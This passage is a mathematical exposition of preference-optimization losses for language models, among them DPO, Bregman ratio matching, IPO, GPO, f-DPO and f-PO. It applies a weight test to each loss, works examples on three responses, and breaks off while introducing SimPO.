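### The optimal policy as a ratio

To apply any of this to preferences, one needs a ratio that data can estimate and that determines the optimal policy. Kim and colleagues find it by rearranging a formula that DPO already uses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the optimal policy's margin $u^*$ satisfies $P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma(u^*)$. The odds that $y_w$ wins are then $e^{u^*}$, which written out in full gives

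$$\frac{P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}{P(y_l\succ y_w\mid x)} = \left[\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}{\pi^*(y_l|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}\right]^{\beta}.$$

Take the power $1/\beta$ of both sides and move the reference policy across. The result is their Proposition 1:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi^*(y_l|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\times\left(\frac{P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}{P(y_l\succ y_w\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

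The right-hand side contains only the reference policy and the preference odds, with no reward or $Z(x)$. In the three-response example, people prefer C to A at odds of four to one, and the reference ratio of C to A is 0.4. The optimal ratio is therefore $0.4\times4=1.6$ at $\beta=1$, $0.4\times2=0.8$ at $\beta=2$ and $0.4\times16=6.4$ at $\beta=0.5$. All three agree with the optimal policies computed earlier from the rewards.

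The ratios determine the policy because the probabilities sum to one. We used this earlier to calculate A's probability of 0.263 from the ratios 1.2 and 1.6.

Kim and colleagues justify this step with a theorem from Meng, Ermon and colleagues (2022). *Concrete Score Matching* Introduces a substitute for the gradient of a log-density on discrete data such as text, where no gradient exists. This *concrete score* lists the relative changes in probability, $(p(x')-p(x))/p(x)$, from a point $x$ to each of its designated neighbours $x'$. Adding one to an entry gives the ratio $p(x')/p(x)$. For the optimal policy at $\beta=1$, the ratios at A for neighbours B and C are 1.2 and 1.6, so the score is $(0.2,\ 0.6)$.

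Meng and colleagues prove that two distributions with the same concrete scores are identical if the links between neighbours connect all the points. Each link gives the ratio of two neighbours' probabilities. Multiplying the ratios along a path gives the ratio between its endpoints, and requiring the probabilities to sum to one sets their scale. For ten responses, nine of the 45 pairwise ratios determine the whole distribution if their links connect all ten. More links can still make estimation from finite samples easier.

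The ratios must also agree with one another. Bradley-Terry odds multiply, so if people prefer B to A and C to B at two to one, they should prefer C to A at four to one. If they prefer C to A at only three to one, the model does not fit, even though their ranking is consistent. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that the preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every triangle of responses. In this example the log-odds sum to $\ln2+\ln2-\ln3$, about 0.29, so no policy can match all three ratios, however large the network. Each generator penalises the mismatch differently, so the losses in the family may be minimised by different policies.

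### The data ratio, the model ratio and their densities

BPO works with the odds for the loser. The *data ratio* of a pair is

$$R_{\text{data}}(x,y_w,y_l) = \frac{P(y_l\succ y_w\mid x)}{P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)},$$

and the *model ratio* is the same odds as implied by the policy,

$$R_\theta(x,y_w,y_l) = \left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]^{\beta} = e^{-u}.$$

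When C is the winner and A is the loser, the data ratio is $0.2/0.8=0.25$. The model ratio starts at 1, because training begins with $\pi_\theta=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and should fall to 0.25. Swapping winner and loser inverts both ratios, so the data ratio becomes 4. By Proposition 1, the model ratio equals the data ratio on every pair exactly when the policy is optimal.

Computing $R_\theta$ takes only the four log-probabilities that DPO already uses. Some other applications of ratio matching need a separate model to estimate the ratio. *One-step Diffusion Models with Bregman Density Ratio Matching* (Zhu, Tsonis and colleagues, 2025) uses Bregman divergences to train a one-step image generator to match a multi-step one, which requires training a classifier to estimate the ratio between the two generators' outputs.

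$R_{\text{data}}$ is a ratio of two densities. The denominator is the distribution of recorded (winner, loser) pairs, and the numerator is the distribution of the same pairs reversed. Out of 100 comparisons between A and C, the dataset holds on average 80 as (C, A) and 20 as (A, C). Reversing every pair gives 20 as (C, A) and 80 as (A, C), so the data ratio at (C, A) is $20/80$.

This requires pairs to be drawn symmetrically. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, write out the standard case, in which both responses are drawn independently from one distribution $\mu$. The probability of drawing $a$ and then $b$ is $\mu(a)\mu(b)$, the same as in the opposite order, so the density of the record ($a$ won, $b$ lost) is proportional to $\mu(a)\mu(b)P(a\succ b)$. Swapping the winner and loser changes only the last factor, so $\mu$ cancels in the ratio of the two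 densities. Under Bradley-Terry preferences, the optimum therefore does not depend on $\mu$, provided that $\mu$ can produce every response. Chen and colleagues point out that the sampling distribution does affect the result when preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model.

The chance that a comparison enters the dataset must not depend on which response won. Kim and colleagues obscure this condition by using one symbol for both the probability that $y_w$ wins and the distribution that supplies the pairs. The condition is easy to break by accident, for example if someone cleaning the dataset deletes half of the comparisons that A won because those labels look like mistakes. That leaves 10 wins for A and 80 for B, so the ratio is 0.125 and every loss in the family will fit odds of eight to one. Drawing the two responses from different models does no harm by itself, as long as the judge's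 choice doesn't depend on which model wrote which response.

What happens if the label does depend on the source? In the Instella-MoE recipe the trace from the 32-billion-parameter model always wins and the one from the 0.6-billion-parameter model always loses. The recorded density of ($a$ won, $b$ lost) is then $p_{\text{strong}}(a)\,p_{\text{weak}}(b)$, and the ratio of reversed to recorded is

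$$\frac{p_{\text{strong}}(b)\,p_{\text{weak}}(a)}{p_{\text{strong}}(a)\,p_{\text{weak}}(b)}.$$

This is the data ratio of a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is $\log p_{\text{strong}}-\log p_{\text{weak}}$. So if both models can produce every response, ratio matching still has a well-defined optimum even though no one has judged the responses. The optimum is the reference policy multiplied by $(p_{\text{strong}}/p_{\text{weak}})^{1/\beta}$ and rescaled. Whether that policy is good depends on whether the developers want text that is typical of the strong model and untypical of the weak one.

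### Removing the unknown data ratio

With both ratios defined, Kim and colleagues measure the gap between them with a Bregman divergence, averaged over recorded pairs:

$$D_h(R_{\text{data}}\|R_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[B_h(R_{\text{data}}\,\|\,R_\theta)\big].$$

Their Theorem 2 states that, with sufficient model capacity, the minimiser is the optimal policy for every strictly convex, twice continuously differentiable $h$. The proof starts from the fact that the divergence is zero only if the two ratios agree on every pair that can occur. Proposition 1 then gives the policy the same pairwise ratios as $\pi^*$, and by the theorem on concrete scores, a policy with those ratios must be $\pi^*$. The proof assumes that every pair of responses has a positive probability of appearing, although chains of comparisons linking all the responses would be enough, as they are for DPO.

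Nobody can compute this divergence, though, because it contains $R_{\text{data}}$. A typical dataset has a single label for each pair, and one label does not reveal the odds. Writing out $B_h$ and separating the terms shows where the difficulty lies:

$$D_h = \mathbb{E}\big[h'(R_\theta)R_\theta - h(R_\theta)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h'(R_\theta)\,R_{\text{data}}\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[h(R_{\text{data}})\big].$$

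The first term depends only on the model, and the last does not affect training because it is independent of the model. In the middle term, averaging over recorded pairs weights each pair by its probability of being recorded, and multiplying that probability by $R_{\text{data}}$ gives the probability of the reversed record. The middle term is therefore the average of $h'(R_\theta)$ over reversed pairs.

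There is no need to collect reversed pairs, since anyone can make them by swapping the two responses in each record. For a record $(y_w,y_l)$, the swapped pair has the model ratio $1/R_\theta$. So the average of $h'(R_\theta)$ over reversed pairs equals the average of $h'(1/R_\theta)$ over the recorded ones, and the usable loss is

$$\mathcal{L}^h_{\text{BPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[h'(R_\theta)R_\theta - h(R_\theta) - h'(1/R_\theta)\big].$$

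Kim and colleagues show in their Theorem 3 that this loss equals $D_h$ up to a constant. They say they were inspired by implicit score matching, an earlier method that removes an unknown target from a loss in a similar way. Here one dataset supplies both sets of samples, whereas in ordinary density-ratio estimation they come from separate sources. *TokenRatio* (2026), for individual tokens, and *BSO* (2026), for safety alignment, also start from ratio matching under a Bregman divergence.

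### The generators and their losses

DPO should be a member of the family, and it is. Kim and colleagues take half of the logistic generator:

$$h(R) = \tfrac12R\log R-\tfrac12(1+R)\log(1+R), \qquad h'(R) = \tfrac12\log R-\tfrac12\log(1+R).$$

In $h'(R)R-h(R)$ the terms with $R\log R$ cancel and $\tfrac12\log(1+R)$ remains. In the swapped term, $\log(1/R)-\log(1+1/R)$ simplifies to $-\log(1+R)$, so $-h'(1/R)$ is also $\tfrac12\log(1+R)$. The recorded order and the reversed order contribute equally, and the total is

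$$\log(1+R_\theta) = \log(1+e^{-u}) = -\log\sigma(u),$$

which is exactly the DPO loss. Without the factor of one half, the result would be twice the DPO loss, with the same minimiser.

The losses for the other generators follow from the same two steps. For KLIEP, $h'(R)=\log R$, so the first part is $R\log R-(R\log R-R)=R$ and the swapped term is $-\log(1/R)=\log R$. The table uses Kim and colleagues' scaling for the generators and omits additive constants from the losses.

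| Name | Generator $h(R)$ | Loss for one recorded pair |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $\tfrac12[R\log R-(1+R)\log(1+R)]$ | $\log(1+R)$ |
| KLIEP | $R\log R-R$ | $R+\log R$ |
| LSIF | $(R-1)^2$ | $R^2-\dfrac{2}{R}$ |
| Basu's power (BA) | $\dfrac{R^{1+\lambda}-R}{\lambda}$ | $R^{1+\lambda}-\dfrac{1+\lambda}{\lambda}R^{-\lambda}$ |
| Scaled Basu's power (SBA) | $\dfrac{R^{1+\lambda}-R}{s\lambda(1+\lambda)}$ | $\dfrac{R^{1+\lambda}}{s(1+\lambda)}-\dfrac{R^{-\lambda}}{s\lambda}$ |

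The parameter $\lambda$ corresponds to $\alpha$ in Sugiyama and colleagues' version, but Kim and colleagues allow any value above −1. Setting $\lambda=1$ in the BA row gives the LSIF loss. The formula is undefined at $\lambda=0$, where one uses its limit, the KLIEP loss. Kim and colleagues also introduce SBA, which divides the BA generator by $s(1+\lambda)$, where $s$ is a positive constant. This rescales the gradient without changing the minimiser. At $\lambda=-\tfrac12$ and $s=4$, the SBA loss is $\sqrt{R}$, or $e^{-u/2}$.

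### Checking the minimum on one pair

The losses in the table look nothing alike, and it is worth verifying on the pair of C and A that they agree. Write $R$ for the model ratio with C as winner. Four fifths of the labels name C as the winner and contribute the loss at $R$. The rest name A and contribute the loss at $1/R$. For KLIEP the expected loss is

$$0.8\,(R+\log R)+0.2\left(\frac1R-\log R\right) = 0.8R+\frac{0.2}{R}+0.6\log R,$$

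and its derivative is

$$0.8-\frac{0.2}{R^2}+\frac{0.6}{R} = \frac{(4R-1)(R+1)}{5R^2}.$$

Since $R$ is positive, the derivative is negative below $R=0.25$ and positive above it, so the only minimum is at the data ratio. For LSIF the expected loss is $0.8(R^2-2/R)+0.2(1/R^2-2R)$, with derivative

$$1.6R+\frac{1.6}{R^2}-\frac{0.4}{R^3}-0.4 = \frac{2\,(4R-1)(R^3+1)}{5R^3}.$$

Again the sign depends only on $4R-1$. The same factor turns up for every generator, because differentiating the general loss gives

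$$(0.8R-0.2)\left[h''(R)+\frac{h''(1/R)}{R^3}\right],$$

and the square bracket is positive whenever $h''$ is. The generator affects how steep the loss is on either side of 0.25 but has no influence on where the bottom lies.

| Model ratio $R$ | DPO | KLIEP | LSIF | SBA ($\lambda=-\tfrac12$, $s=4$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start of training) | 0.693 | 1.000 | −1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.544 | 0.384 | −2.400 | 0.849 |
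| 0.25 (data ratio) | 0.500 | 0.168 | −3.250 | 0.800 |
| 0.1 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 3.968 | 0.885 |

Numbers from different columns are not comparable, and a negative LSIF loss is normal. Within a column, the excess over the minimum is the divergence $D_h$, by Theorem 3. For KLIEP, the divergence from a data ratio of 0.25 to a model ratio of 1 is 0.403, and for the reversed pair, with a data ratio of 4, 2.545. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, these sum to 0.832, the drop in the KLIEP column from 1.000 to 0.168.

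These minima depend on the minority labels. On the label (C, A) alone, the KLIEP loss $R+\log R$ falls without limit as $R$ approaches zero, and the LSIF loss falls much faster because of its term $-2/R$. The DPO loss also keeps falling, but never below zero. The difference comes from the swapped term $-h'(1/R)$, which is bounded below only if $h'$ is bounded above, as it is for the logistic generator. *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* (2020) includes a bounded derivative in its definition of ratio matching and restricts the ratio to a fixed range. KLIEP and LSIF satisfy that condition only if the model ratio stays away from extreme values.

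## Testing whether a loss keeps the optimal policy

Papers usually state a new preference loss as a formula in the margin $u$, without a generator. The slope of the loss is enough to determine whether it keeps the optimal policy, so we don't need to find a convex $h$ that produces the formula.

### The weight test

Let one recorded pair contribute $\varphi(u)$ to the loss, so that its pair weight is $w(u)=-\varphi'(u)$. Suppose people prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $p$, and let $u$ be the margin of $y$ over $y'$. A share $p$ of the labels contributes $\varphi(u)$ and the rest contributes $\varphi(-u)$. The derivative of the expected loss is

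$$-p\,w(u)+(1-p)\,w(-u),$$

which is zero where $w(-u)/w(u)=p/(1-p)$. The optimal policy's margin is the log-odds, so there $p/(1-p)=e^u$. For the minimum to fall on the log-odds whatever $p$ is, the weight must satisfy

$$w(-u)=e^{u}\,w(u)\quad\text{for every } u.$$

If the weight $w(u)$ is also positive, this condition is sufficient. Substituting the condition turns the derivative into $w(u)\,[(1-p)e^u-p]$, which is negative when $u$ is below the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and positive when $u$ is above, so the minimum is at the log-odds.

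DPO's weight passes the test because $\sigma(u)=e^u\sigma(-u)$. At $u=\ln 4$, DPO gives minority labels a weight of 0.8 and majority labels a weight of 0.2. Every loss that passes the test has the same four-to-one ratio at this value of $u$, but the weights themselves can differ. KLIEP's are 5 and 1.25, and LSIF's are 32.5 and 8.125.

If a loss passes the test, the ratio of its weight to DPO's is the same at $u$ and $-u$. A loss that keeps the optimal policy can therefore emphasise pairs with large margins or small ones, but it must rescale DPO's weight by the same factor at margins of 2 and −2. Sums and positive multiples of passing losses also pass, so it is safe to mix two of them.

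An even quicker check is to differentiate the condition at $u=0$, which gives $\varphi''(0)=\tfrac12|\varphi'(0)|$. A smooth loss must satisfy this equation to keep the optimal policy, but satisfying it isn't sufficient.

This applies to losses that depend on the policy only through the margin. An added supervised term on the preferred response depends on that response's absolute probability, so it can move the minimum even if the pairwise part passes the test.

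### Every Bregman loss passes, and so does nothing else

Differentiating the BPO loss with respect to $R$ gives $h''(R)R+h''(1/R)/R^2$, and $R=e^{-u}$ means that $dR/du=-R$. The pair weight is therefore

$$w(u)=R^2h''(R)+\frac{h''(1/R)}{R}.$$

Replacing $u$ by $-u$ replaces $R$ by $1/R$, which gives $h''(1/R)/R^2+R\,h''(R)$. That is $w(u)/R$, or $e^u w(u)$, so every member of the family passes.

The converse holds too. Given a continuous, positive weight that passes, define a generator by

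$$h''(R)=\frac{w(-\log R)}{2R^2}.$$

Substituting this into the formula for the BPO weight gives $w$. Every loss of the margin that keeps the optimum and has such a weight therefore belongs to the BPO family and corresponds to a choice of generator.

For instance, the *Savage loss* from classification is $\sigma(-u)^2$. Its weight is $2\sigma(u)\sigma(-u)^2$, which passes the test, and the recipe gives the generator $h(R)=\frac{1}{2(1+R)}$. This loss is not convex in the margin. It flattens out at 1 as $u$ falls, so a pair that the model ranks very wrongly contributes almost no gradient. The generator is still convex, which is all the BPO theorem requires.

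### Proper scoring rules

Statisticians know the weight test in another form. A *scoring rule* penalises a probability forecast once the outcome is known. It is *proper* if reporting the true probability minimises the expected penalty, and *strictly proper* if no other report does as well.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is 0.8. If the penalty is the square of the probability given to the outcome that did not happen, the expected penalty is $0.8\times0.04+0.2\times0.64=0.16$ for reporting 0.8 and 0.2 for reporting that rain is certain, so the forecaster does better by reporting honestly. If the penalty is the probability itself, the expected penalty for reporting 0.8 rises to 0.32 while the one for certainty stays at 0.2, so the forecaster should exaggerate.

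A preference model with margin $u$ predicts that the first response in a pair wins with probability $q=\sigma(u)$, which equals the true win rate exactly when $u$ equals the log-odds of that rate. A margin loss therefore keeps the optimal policy exactly when it is a strictly proper penalty on $q$, meaning that its expected value is lowest only when $q$ is the true win rate. DPO's loss is the logarithmic rule $-\log q$, and the squared penalty in the rain example, $(1-q)^2$, is the Savage loss.

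*DPO Unchained* (Zhou et al.) builds on this theory, which goes back to Savage in 1971. It cites a general result that every proper loss corresponds to a Bregman divergence, and vice versa. This is why ratio matching and scoring rules lead to the same family.

### Separating the regulariser from the fitting loss

Zhou and colleagues vary DPO's KL penalty, choice model and log-loss independently. The penalty can be any Bregman divergence between the policy and the reference that comes from a proper loss. The choice model can be any $P(y\succ y')=F(r(y)-r(y'))$ with $F$ strictly increasing and $F(z)+F(-z)\le1$. The sum can be below one because they let people decline to choose. The normalising constant $Z(x)$ still cancels between two responses to the same prompt.

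Their main theorem concerns the fitting loss. For any strictly increasing function $\psi$ on the real line, and any strictly increasing link $\tilde F$ from the real line to probabilities, some strictly proper loss has a component $\tilde\ell_0$ with

$$\psi(z)=\tilde\ell_0\big(\tilde F(z)\big).$$

The training loss applies $\psi$ to the negative of the margin. The proof constructs the proper loss explicitly and does not require $\psi$ to be convex. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a designer can choose the loss without tying it to a model of human choice, and that non-convex losses are legitimate. The result does not cover losses that decrease and then increase again, such as the squared loss.

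The theorem does not show that every increasing $\psi$ preserves the optimal policy of a given choice model. A proper loss for a yes-or-no event has two penalties, one for each outcome. The theorem takes $\psi$ as the first and constructs a partner for the second. Preference training, however, places the winner first in every record and applies the same $\psi$ to each. This loss is proper only if the partner is the mirror image of $\psi$, which the theorem does not guarantee.

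The exponential loss $e^{-u}$ fails the test alone but passes once its partner is added. Training on $e^{-u}$ alone gives $e^{2u}=p/(1-p)$ for each pair, so $u$ is half the log-odds, while the optimal policy requires the full log-odds. Under Bradley-Terry, the partner is $-u$. Adding it gives $e^{-u}-u$, or $R+\log R$ with $R=e^{-u}$, which is the KLIEP loss.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a non-convex loss $\psi_a$ on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. It equals $e^{-u}$ for margins $u$ of at least $\log(2/a)$ and levels off towards $a$ below that. It won 54.5% of comparisons against the exponential loss at $a=6$ and 44.6% at $a=10$, averaged over two runs. For $u$ above $\log(a/2)$, its weight at $-u$ is $a^2/4$ times its weight at $u$. At $a=6$, any pair with a win rate above 0.9 therefore has no finite best margin, and at $a=3$ the threshold is $9/13$, about 0.69. Its minimiser therefore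 differs from DPO's, though this doesn't make it a bad loss.

### Convex losses that get the order right

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (GPO; Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats preference training as binary classification and allows the loss to be any convex function $f$ of the margin, provided $f$ slopes downward at zero. GPO covers DPO, SLiC and IPO, and adds losses that classification researchers had used for decades.

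The downward slope is related to a classical requirement that the fitted margin should have the correct sign. Getting its size right is a stronger demand. The table applies the weight test to the six losses that Tang and colleagues list. (They call all six convex, though the Savage loss is not.)

| Loss | Formula | $\varphi''(0)/\lvert\varphi'(0)\rvert$ | Best margin at $p=0.8$ | Keeps the optimum |
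|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $\log(1+e^{-u})$ | 0.5 | 1.386 | yes |
| Savage | $\sigma(-u)^2$ | 0.5 | 1.386 | yes |
| Exponential | $e^{-u}$ | 1 | 0.693 | no |
| Squared (IPO) | $(u-1)^2$ | 1 | 0.6 | no |
| Truncated quadratic | $\max(0,1-u)^2$ | 1 | 0.6 | no |
| Hinge (SLiC) | $\max(0,1-u)$ | 0 | 1 | no |

The exponential loss fails the test, but halving $\beta$ corrects it. Trained at $\beta$, the loss fits half the preference log-odds, which gives the optimal policy for $2\beta$. Training at 0.05 therefore gives the optimal policy for $\beta=0.1$. The exponential loss with $\beta$ halved is the SBA loss with $\lambda=-\tfrac12$ and $s=4$.

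Tang and colleagues expand the loss around the reference policy and find that, to second order, it behaves like IPO with the regularisation strength multiplied by $\varphi''(0)/|\varphi'(0)|$, the ratio in the third column. This ratio is 0.5 for every smooth loss that preserves the optimum, so these losses all act alike early in training, apart from an overall scale. Losses that fail the test regularise by different amounts, so comparing them at a single $\beta$ is less informative. In Tang and colleagues' summarisation experiments, the GPO losses performed about equally well once $\beta$ was tuned for each.

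GPO also has an equivalence theorem, which resembles the BPO guarantee but is weaker. It guarantees only that the minimiser of a GPO loss is the RLHF-optimal policy for whatever reward minimises the same loss. For the hinge loss, that is the reward hinge regression would fit, which is not the true reward under Bradley-Terry labels.

SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses the hinge loss, and its original version also has a supervised term. The hinge loss has a constant gradient until the margin reaches 1 and zero gradient after that. For a single pair with any win rate above one half, the expected loss is lowest at a margin of exactly 1, so the margin shows which response is preferred but not how strongly. In the three-response example, the three margins cannot all be 1, because the margin of C over A is the sum of the other two. If the pairs are equally common, the minimum is at 1 for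 B over A, 1 for C over B and 2 for C over A. At $\beta=1$ this gives the policy (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). Raising B's win rate over A from 2/3 to 0.9 would not change this policy.

That doesn't solve the KL-regularised problem with the Bradley-Terry reward, though it may be acceptable to someone who wants a ranking with some separation and doesn't want training to widen it further.

### IPO changes the target on purpose

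Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) comes from Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They begin with a general objective,

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi(P(y\succ y'))\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution that supplied the responses, $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. With $\Psi$ set to the log-odds, Bradley-Terry preferences give back the optimum of RLHF and DPO.

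"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" criticises the use of log-odds. Raising a win rate from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70 to the log-odds, about as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.67. When the labels are unanimous, the win rate is 1 and the log-odds are infinite, so the KL penalty has no effect and the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability however large $\tau$ is.

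Unanimity is common in small samples. If people truly prefer C to A four times out of five, three comparisons will all favour C with probability 0.51. Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF is less affected by such unanimity because reward models underfit in practice and never reach infinite scores. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

IPO therefore sets $\Psi(p)=p$, which is bounded. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the result as the RLHF problem with the reward replaced by the probability that a response beats one drawn from the reference policy. The optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(P(y\succ\mu)/\tau)$, where $P(y\succ\mu)$ is the average win rate of $y$ against draws from $\mu$.

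To train towards it, write $\rho=u/\beta$ for the unscaled log-ratio margin of $y$ over $y'$. The target is $\rho=[P(y\succ\mu)-P(y'\succ\mu)]/\tau$, but a single label does not reveal an average win rate. Azar and colleagues show that one can regress $\rho$ on $I/\tau$ instead, where $I$ is 1 if $y$ won and 0 if it lost. For an individual pair this has the wrong expected value. It works on average because both responses come from the same distribution and $\rho$ is a difference of two single-response terms. Using each record in both orders then gives the IPO loss:

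$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(\rho-\tfrac1\tau\big)^2+\rho^2\Big]=\Big(\rho-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2+\text{constant}.$$

For a single pair of responses with win rate $p$, IPO's loss has its minimum at a margin of $\rho=(p-\tfrac12)/\tau$. If one response always wins, this margin is $1/(2\tau)$, whereas DPO's would grow without bound. As the win rate rises from 0.8 to 0.99, DPO's target margin grows from 1.39 to 4.60, while IPO's grows only from $0.3/\tau$ to $0.49/\tau$.

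The weight test shows that no loss can both preserve the optimal policy and give unanimous labels a finite margin. The log-odds of a unanimous pair are infinite, so a loss that recovers log-odds must keep increasing the margin, however large it already is. IPO stops at a finite margin, which makes it robust to unanimous labels but also makes it fail the test.

In the three-response example with $\tau=1$ and equally common pairs, the average win rates of A, B and C are 0.344, 0.5 and 0.656, counting each response's comparison with itself as one half. IPO uses these win rates as rewards, and its optimal policy is (0.445, 0.312, 0.243). This policy stays close to the reference because the rewards are probabilities and span only 0.31, while the Bradley-Terry rewards span 1.386. Because the reward scales differ, $\tau=0.1$ and $\beta=0.1$ are not comparable settings.

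IPO's lone-pair targets are not additive even when the preferences fit Bradley-Terry. The targets for B over A and C over B are each $0.167/\tau$, but the target for C over A is $0.3/\tau$, which is less than their sum. IPO's optimum is therefore a compromise that depends on how often each pair occurs. Chen and colleagues write this optimum explicitly as a function of the preferences, the reference policy and $\mu$. If $\mu$ is the reference policy instead of uniform, the optimum in the example moves only to (0.445, 0.313, 0.242), but the difference could be larger in other cases. Under Bradley-Terry preferences, DPO's optimum does not depend on how often each pair occurs.

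IPO still has a clear meaning when preferences are cyclic. *Cal-DPO* (2024) counts this as a potential advantage of both IPO and SLiC over DPO. The claim is stronger for IPO, because minimising its loss exactly solves a stated objective, even if no reward function underlies the labels.

### Changing the penalty: f-DPO and χPO

The losses so far keep DPO's margin and change the function applied to it. f-DPO does the reverse. It keeps the logistic loss and replaces the KL penalty with an *f-divergence*,

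$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right),$$

where $f$ is convex with $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the usual KL penalty, and $f(t)=-\log t$ gives the *forward* KL divergence, with policy and reference exchanged.

To find the new optimal policy, maximise $\sum_y\pi(y)r(y)-\beta D_f$ subject to the probabilities summing to one. With a multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint, setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

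$$r(y)-\beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)-\lambda=0,\qquad \pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,(f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right).$$

The multiplier cancels in the difference between two responses, so DPO's margin can be replaced by $\beta[f'(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})]$ for the winner minus the same quantity for the loser. The logistic loss passes the weight test with this new margin. f-DPO therefore recovers the correct log-odds, but the policy with those log-odds differs from DPO's.

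Kim and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a formula that is wrong in general. Their appendix gives the optimum as $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(f')^{-1}(r/\beta)$ divided by its sum, which puts the normaliser outside the inverse function. This is correct for the ordinary KL penalty but not for other divergences. Under KL, $(f')^{-1}$ is an exponential, so adding a constant to its argument multiplies its output by a constant.

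For forward KL, $(f')^{-1}(s)=-1/s$, so the outside formula divides by zero for A, whose reward is 0. Shifting all the rewards down by 2 avoids this and gives (0.310, 0.285, 0.405), but shifting them down by 3 gives (0.396, 0.309, 0.295), even though such shifts cannot change the solution of the stated problem. With the multiplier inside, the policy at $\beta=1$ is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\lambda-r(y))$. The probabilities sum to one at $\lambda=1.821$, which gives (0.275, 0.266, 0.460). As a check, $-0.2/0.460+0.5/0.275$ equals $\ln4$, the log-odds of C over A, up to rounding.

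Forward KL becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to a response that the reference can produce, so it suits someone who wants to keep the reference's variety. χPO instead uses the χ² divergence to try to prevent over-optimisation. For that divergence alone, $f(t)=\tfrac12(t-1)^2$ and $(f')^{-1}(s)=1+s$, so each response's reference probability is multiplied by $1+(r-\bar r)/\beta$, where $r$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward under the reference. In the example, this gives (0.257, 0.362, 0.380), with less probability on C than under DPO because the multipliers grow linearly with reward rather than exponentially. If $\beta$ is below 0.485, the formula makes A's probability negative. The true solution sets that probability to zero, where the margin equation no longer holds. f-DPO's conditions on $f$ exclude such cases.

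Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that both methods fall outside the framework of *DPO Unchained*. Their regularisers are Bregman divergences, and the KL penalty is both a Bregman divergence and an f-divergence. They also prove that with more than two responses, the KL penalty is the only choice for which each response's penalty depends only on that response's probability.

### Matching the optimal policy directly: EXO and f-PO

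A loss can also keep $\pi^*$ as the target but change how training measures the distance to it. According to Kim and colleagues, EXO (efficient exact optimization) is based on the observation that DPO amounts to minimising a forward KL divergence between the policy and $\pi^*$, and it uses the reverse KL divergence instead. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025) extend this to general f-divergences in *f-PO*. An f-divergence with $f$ strictly convex at 1 is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the full method keeps the optimum.

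The price is a trained reward model, and samples to estimate the normalisers, so full f-PO gives up much of what made DPO attractive.

A version for ordinary preference pairs uses only the two recorded responses and assigns the winner a reward of 1 and the loser 0. Without label smoothing, its loss is $f(q)$, where $q=\sigma(u)$ is the model's win probability. The weight test then simplifies to requiring that $q\,f'(q)$ stay the same when $q$ is replaced by $1-q$. Both $f(q)=-\log q$, which gives DPO, and $f(q)=(1-q)^2$, the Savage loss, pass this test.

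Most choices fail. Kim and colleagues use the *Jeffreys divergence*, the sum of the two KL divergences, with $f(q)=(q-1)\log q$. When the true win rate is 0.8, the expected loss is

$$0.8\,(q-1)\log q-0.2\,q\log(1-q),$$

and its minimum is at $q=0.686$. The model learns odds of about 2.2 to one where people's odds are four to one. Their own argument treats $q^{1-q}$ as the probability of the observed label and equates it with 0.8, which would put $q$ at 0.58. But the corresponding quantity for the other label, $(1-q)^q$, does not complete it to one, so the two are not probabilities of a binary outcome. They are right that the optimum moves, and wrong about where it goes. In the three-response example this version of f-PO gives roughly (0.36, 0.32, 0.32), with A still on top.

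### Which ratios can go into a Bregman loss

Kim and colleagues propose combining BPO with other methods by replacing the model ratio $R_\theta$ with one built from the other method's margin. They suggest that any DPO variant in the form of a logistic regression can be extended this way, but that claim is too broad.

The label swap in the BPO derivation requires that reversing a pair inverts the ratio:

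$$R(x,y_l,y_w)=\frac{1}{R(x,y_w,y_l)}.$$

The data ratio always has this property. If the model ratio lacks it, the swap is invalid, and no policy could match the data ratio in both orders. A simple way to test a proposed ratio is to check that it equals 1 when both responses are the same.

f-DPO's ratio satisfies the condition because its margin is a difference of two terms with the same form. One can therefore fit f-DPO's target with any generator, and all of them will agree on that target.

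SimPO is more awkward. It does without the reference policy and divides each log-probability by the length of the response. Its margin is

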